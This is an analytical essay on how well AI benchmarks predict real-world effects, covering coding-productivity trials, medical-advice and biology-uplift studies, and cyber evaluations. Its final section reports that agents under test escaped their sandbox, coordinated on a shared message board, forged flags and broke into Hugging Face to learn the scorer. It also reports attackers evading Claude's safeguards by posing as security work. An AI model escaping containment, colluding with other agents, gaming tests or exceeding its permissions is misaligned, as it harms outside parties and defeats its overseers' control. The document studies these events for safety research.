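In early 2025 the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial to test whether such models saved programmers time. Sixteen developers brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

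The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39% longer. This is better evidence that users' own impressions are unreliable than that AI doesn't help programmers. The result is often cited for the second claim, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from a trial with 16 people who knew their own code extremely well.

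METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

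METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others from taking part.

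*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to account for the tasks and developers missing from the experiment. It deliberately assumes large benefits for them and still estimates an overall speedup of only about 20%. However, nobody knows how much faster the missing developers really were, and METR is now considering other designs, such as short, intensive experiments with higher pay.

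### More code, but how much more software?

Trials of single tasks can't show what happens when a whole company uses AI for months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) per engineer within a year.

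The number per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, which removes the effect of anything that changed for the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46.

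Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods compare new users only with people who have not yet started. The average effects of adoption under these methods are 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

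The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though a public target also gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. AI seems to have helped mainly in newer code. Adopting it raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant. This may partly explain why Becker and colleagues found no benefit in mature projects.

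The extra code had to be reviewed, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But that figure wouldn't show slower damage, such as code that nobody understands.

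Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who were using AI privately. Their estimates for a typical week's work with all the tools up to autonomous agents were as follows.

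| Stage of the work | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, stages of the work that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other.

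A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let *x* be the amount of code and *y* the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and, for simplicity, given equal weight. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (0.5*x*⁻³ + 0.5*y*⁻³)^(−1/3). If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Different weights would still limit what faster coding alone can achieve. The same is true of a harmful project in which AI speeds up one stage and people have to do the next, although its elasticity could be quite different.

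More releases don't necessarily mean more use either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that the number of new apps rose overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### When the user can't describe the problem

In programming, the user is usually an expert who can tell whether the answer works. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people without that advantage. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems that included irrelevant details, and 1,298 people in the UK said what conditions might be involved and what kind of care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use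 one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

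The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message was incomplete, and only 7 of those users added more symptoms later. Many users also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final choices were hardly more accurate than the models' lists. Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice. Two users described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

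Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

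*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes predicting the results of human trials from benchmark scores. Bean and colleagues' findings are a problem for this proposal but don't refute it, because their study compared scenarios rather than generations of models. It included only three models, which is too few to tell whether people generally do better with a higher-scoring one. The data also come from August to October 2024, and newer models might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results for real users or just widen the gap between the two.

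The same difficulty could limit a novice who wanted help with something dangerous. But the participants in this trial had a few minutes and were paid £2.25, whereas a determined person could spend weeks asking follow-up questions.

### Research without an answer key

AI agents can do most of the work without a human user, but people still have to decide whether it was worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, internet access, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would any submission.

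The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

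The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Two papers are a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first scaffold is unlikely to be the main cause. Stronger models have come out since.

METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations,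 its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding answers that a program can check, which works well for coding and mathematics but badly for choosing a research question. Most benchmarks also depend on automatic checking, so they tend to test the kinds of task that developers can best train models to do. A rising score may therefore be weak evidence that models are getting better at the rest of a job.

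METR has also tried measuring research in dollars. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement, with the AI cheaper below it and the human cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1 and 1.5%. The human cost is a rough guess based on two interviews and an AI model's estimates. Still, measuring in dollars has an advantage over measuring in hours because it includes the cost of running the AI and its experiments.

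In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that the real tasks AI can complete are far shorter than METR's graph suggests. He also says that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the graph predicted. These usage records aren't a controlled test, since employees choose which tasks to hand over and companies choose what to publish, but they cover the messy work that METR's original tasks left out.

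### Where scores were too low

Scores can also understate what people get from a model, especially if the score comes from a single attempt soon after release. At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as the developer gained experience. A benchmark run before release can't measure gains from practice. He and colleagues couldn't separate those gains from the effect of better models, because both developers and models improved over the same months, but AI was much more valuable to those developers in April 2026 than in their first weeks with it.

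Even in the medical trial, benchmark scores didn't always overstate real results. In 4 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, people chose the right kind of care at least as often as the model correctly answered the related exam questions.

The largest claim of this kind concerns Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, far more than METR's trials with open-source developers had found. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That is doubtful because the developers Demirer and colleagues studied wrote 17 times as many lines but released only 1.3 times as much software.

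## Do biology tests predict help to someone who wants to cause harm?

Researchers can't watch people build biological weapons, so they test parts of the work or harmless substitutes for it. The cheapest tests ask a model questions, with no user involved. Others ask people without training in biology to solve problems at a computer, some with AI and some without. The most demanding tests have such people work in a real laboratory for weeks. The tests without users can replace the trials with people only if their scores predict the trials' results.

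### Knowledge and troubleshooting

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test, which is the cheapest kind to run. Its 4,157 questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The experts who wrote them didn't want to publish instructions for an attack, so they asked about precursors to hazardous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics, and removed sensitive material. Their goal was to help with unlearning, which means training a model to lose hazardous knowledge while it keeps the rest. A model that scores high on the biology questions knows a lot about topics close to the dangerous ones, but the score doesn't show whether it could help someone whose experiment has failed.

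The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer, because its questions are about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026), leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61% on their own.

The experts' low score is partly due to the marking. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Suppose a question has seven statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time. The chance of getting all seven right is 0.8⁷, or 21%. A model that judges each statement correctly 92.5% of the time would score 58%. So the experts may know far more than a fifth of the answers, and the models' lead in knowledge may be smaller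 than their lead in scores. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague.

Newer benchmarks give models messier problems. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories in drug discovery and genomics. An AI agent receives the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must choose the next experiment. The marking uses 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with a margin of about 7 or 8 points either way. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one without a one-sentence hint, although they had the knowledge to do so.

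These models are newer than the ones that outscored the virologists, so success at diagnosing a problem that someone else has described doesn't guarantee success at deciding what to do. But an agent could lose marks for choosing a sensible experiment that differs from the laboratory's own choice. OpenAI had a similar reason for making BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than everyday data.

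### Novices at a computer

The first trials with human participants found that AI gave them little help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which OpenAI asked 100 participants about creating biological threats and gave some of them access to GPT-4. The answers from people with GPT-4 were at most slightly more accurate than those from people with only the internet, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. In an exercise by the think tank RAND, AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

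Anthropic later gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no trial of this kind for the other six developers it reviewed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. With at most ten people in a group, though, one or two unusually able participants can change the result.

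Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Participants in the AI group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

| Task set | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
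| A DNA design task that requires programming | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology problems | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the first two tests, novices with AI also beat the experts, who scored 22.2% and 31.0%. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%.

Novices were roughly three and a half times as accurate with AI as without it. The headline figure of "4.16×" more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds. The novices' accuracy without AI was about 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. The effect is large, but it comes from few people. The same ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it, while the other 47 did the programming tasks.

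These results are also weaker evidence about uplift than they seem. If a model can answer a benchmark question, a novice can get the question right by copying the model's answer. The models alone often scored higher than people using them (60.5% against 42.2% on LAB-Bench, for example), and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The trial therefore partly measured whether people accepted answers that the models could already give.

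The exception was the long-form virology problems, where AI didn't improve participants' scores. All participants had the scientific paper on which the problems were based, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of the searching that AI would otherwise have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is hard to interpret.

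About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards did hardly anything to prevent misuse. That seems too strong, because many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory skills, which there is little reason to block. Someone who openly asked for help with a weapon might have had more trouble.

### Novices in a laboratory

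*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether the help that novices get from a model on a computer carries over to physical laboratory work. Earlier laboratory trials had been short or had no more than ten participants. This one had 153, who attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

After everyone had four hours of training in using AI, 77 of them were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. All had at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. Because 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, they weren't representative of the general public. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

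The participants had five tasks that simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were the core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

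Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early, this difference was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%). This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and having AI may have influenced who stayed.

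AI did seem to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group succeeded. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Joe Torres, who co-led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

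### What nine successes can show

The trial was too imprecise to rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, about 17% would succeed with it at the upper end of the interval.

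Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of participants to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%, so they clearly overestimated what these novices could do with these models in eight weeks. The trial is better evidence about how many people succeed with AI than about how much AI improves their chances.

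To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. Most of the information comes from tasks that many people completed. The gain in precision therefore depends on assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so that its effect on growing cells is evidence of its effect on producing a virus. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that successes had been rare, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

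Even so, AI probably helped much less in the laboratory than in the computer-based trial, where it more than tripled accuracy. Both trials used models from mid-2025, but the comparison isn't exact because the people, tasks and measures were different. Still, anyone who had predicted the laboratory result from benchmark scores would have overestimated how much AI helped. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the result and one another's forecasts.

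### Poor technique or bad advice?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. If so, benchmark scores make models look more dangerous than they are, and better chatbot answers won't help novices much. The popularity of YouTube supports this explanation, since a video can show a technique instead of just describing it.

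The results for single tasks partly contradict that claim. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard without a teacher. Yet more than half the participants succeeded without AI, and AI seemed to help more with this task than with any other. The models did badly on the DNA task, where much of the difficulty was in the computer analysis, and they often recommended the wrong materials.

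Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks to see where people had gone wrong on the DNA task. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, and 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%. Dividing by all 56 gives 21%, and makes it look as though the other 44 failed at the bench.

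If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who started with a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people failed despite a workable plan. The DNA task was also only one of the three participants had to complete.

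Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This is good evidence that a new trial could find more uplift. But no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published yet, so nobody knows how much the better advice would improve novices' lab work.

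The 2025 trial could have overestimated or underestimated what an attacker could do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to join the steps into one project. A real attacker wouldn't have these advantages and might also face the classifiers. But participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study outside the sessions and couldn't ask another person for help. Forty percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, though it isn't clear that this held them back, since neither uploading more images nor using AI more was associated with success at growing cells.

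### What the developers concluded

Developers had to decide before the laboratory results were available. As a precaution, OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for its user, as "High" in biological capability in July 2025. It was the first OpenAI product to reach that level, which means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was still at "High" in September 2026 and had not reached the next level, according to Notebookcheck.

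Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, use two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, though it acknowledged uncertainty. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

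These judgements rest on more than question-and-answer benchmarks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, also lists long virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, a trial with human participants and probing by experts. Still, the 2025 laboratory trial is some evidence against the need for the earliest precautions. Its participants used Claude Opus 4 among other models, and they completed the core sequence no more often with AI than without it. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it had claimed only that it couldn't rule out the model being dangerous. The trial also doesn't rule out that AI doubles the success rate.

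The trial also has little bearing on CB-2, because novices are not the people most likely to design a new weapon. Anthropic has tested how much a model helps trained biologists, but only by scoring their written plans. In a trial for its Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully viable. No trial of trained biologists using AI in a laboratory seems to have been published, which is the largest gap in the evidence.

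### Which tests would settle it?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had criticised the tests behind such judgements in 2024, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. He argued that a model that fails an easy biology test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so once the best models pass, the test no longer provides evidence that they are safe. In 2025, Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion about developers' evaluations. They found that public benchmarks saturate rapidly, with uncertain implications for risk, and that the existing tests don't fully address the strongest sceptics' objections.

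Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether benchmarks predict uplift. In his lessons from the laboratory trial, published by METR (2026), he argues against testing every model this way because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and because four leading models came out while the trial was running.

*BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, argues that trials are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace tests that involve only the model. Righetti agrees that trials can't replace other tests, but disputes the point about cost. His trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but Righetti notes that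 models often outscore the experts within months, and the benchmark then loses much of its value for ruling out danger. He thinks the shortage of people who can organise trials is a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the laboratory trial.

Trials with experts would be harder still, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is less clearly defined in new research than in an established procedure. Even frequent trials would leave months in which a new model was available but untested. Righetti accepts this delay only where a developer can undo a release and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

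## Do hacking tests predict real attacks?

A hacking test can be far more realistic than a biology test, because a tester can build a network of ordinary computers and let a model break into it without hurting anyone. Real attacks also happen constantly, and some are well documented, so researchers can compare test scores with real attacks.

### Puzzles, known flaws and whole networks

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve hidden text called the flag. Before April 2025, no model could solve AISI's expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and its designers have made sure it contains a weakness.

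Other tests give the model a program with a known flaw. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, the model has to exploit the flaw to obtain the flag. This is closer to an attacker's work, but an attacker also has to reach the program and know what to do after breaking in.

AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test whether a model can combine all these steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

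Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at this range, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial site's control systems, are stronger evidence. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

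These networks are easier to attack than many real ones. AISI says they have no active defenders and lack common defensive tools, and that the model starts with access to the network. The model also isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can keep trying after a failure. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. On a well-defended network, the first failure might alert a security team and end the attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

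The results could also be too low. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. AISI has since built a defended range, Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra broke into in every run it completed.

### How fast the scores rose

AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for general software work. It uses shorter tasks than those in the ranges and requires an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

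In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

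The estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data on software tasks. However, AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI sets low so that results are comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. An attacker can use as many tokens as they can afford, so these horizons are useful for tracking progress but understate what the models can do.

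### What attackers did with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The group succeeded in a few cases. According to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input*, the AI carried out about 80 to 90% of the operation, while people set objectives, reviewed its output and stepped in at key decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by passing the operation off as legitimate security work.

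Test results for models from that time gave little sign that AI could do most of the work in a real espionage campaign. Sonnet 4.5, with its horizon of 16 minutes, came out about six weeks before the disclosure, and no model finished The Last Ones until the following April. But these tests measured what a model could do alone. In the campaign, people made the most important decisions, so the model mainly had to do the shorter tasks in between well. The group also had about 30 targets, so it could fail against most of them and still succeed.

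Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% describes how the attackers divided the work between AI and people, and doesn't measure uplift. If it refers to labour, and the human part took as long as before, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. But the group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, and there is no comparison group to check this against.

A later case is stronger evidence of uplift. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and reached 400 million records. The security company Check Point found that Claude Code had generated and run about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers. Handling that much data would normally take a team of analysts, but the attacker analysed it with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones had already surpassed. Testing only the newest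 models would have missed part of what made this attack possible.

Cost can matter more to an attacker than a high success rate. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026, a hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites and left them unattended. Over the next few weeks, the agents breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, using about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models. That success rate of about 8% would look poor on a benchmark, but at about $4 per attempt, each breach cost only about $50 in tokens.

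A benchmark that reported cost as well as accuracy would have been more informative about this attack. It would still have needed a realistic mix of targets, because the agents only had to find the weakly defended companies among the 1,200. AISI's undefended ranges may be a better guide to attacks like this than to an attack on a particular well-protected company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

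In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company while being tested on ExploitGym. They were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they exploited previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran for them, created a shared message board and got online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

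OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions.

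No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and the attack did not improve their scores.

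Earlier tests had shown that models were good at hacking. In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as "High" in cyber capability as a precaution, the first time the company had done so at a launch. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks. Anyone following these results had good reason to think that a new model could do serious damage if people directed it to, but the scores gave them no reason to expect that hundreds of agents would organise themselves to attack a company in order to cheat on a test.

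The model that drove the attack was unreleased and similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first classified a model as "Critical", its highest level, on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra that rating. The move from "High" to "Critical" took about seven months, and the most serious incident happened during that time, with models that OpenAI had not classified as "Critical".

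Several things besides hacking skill made the attack possible. The most important for anyone who relies on benchmarks is that the agents worked together, which a test that scores each agent separately can't measure. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the group's results, even if it had run for a very long time.

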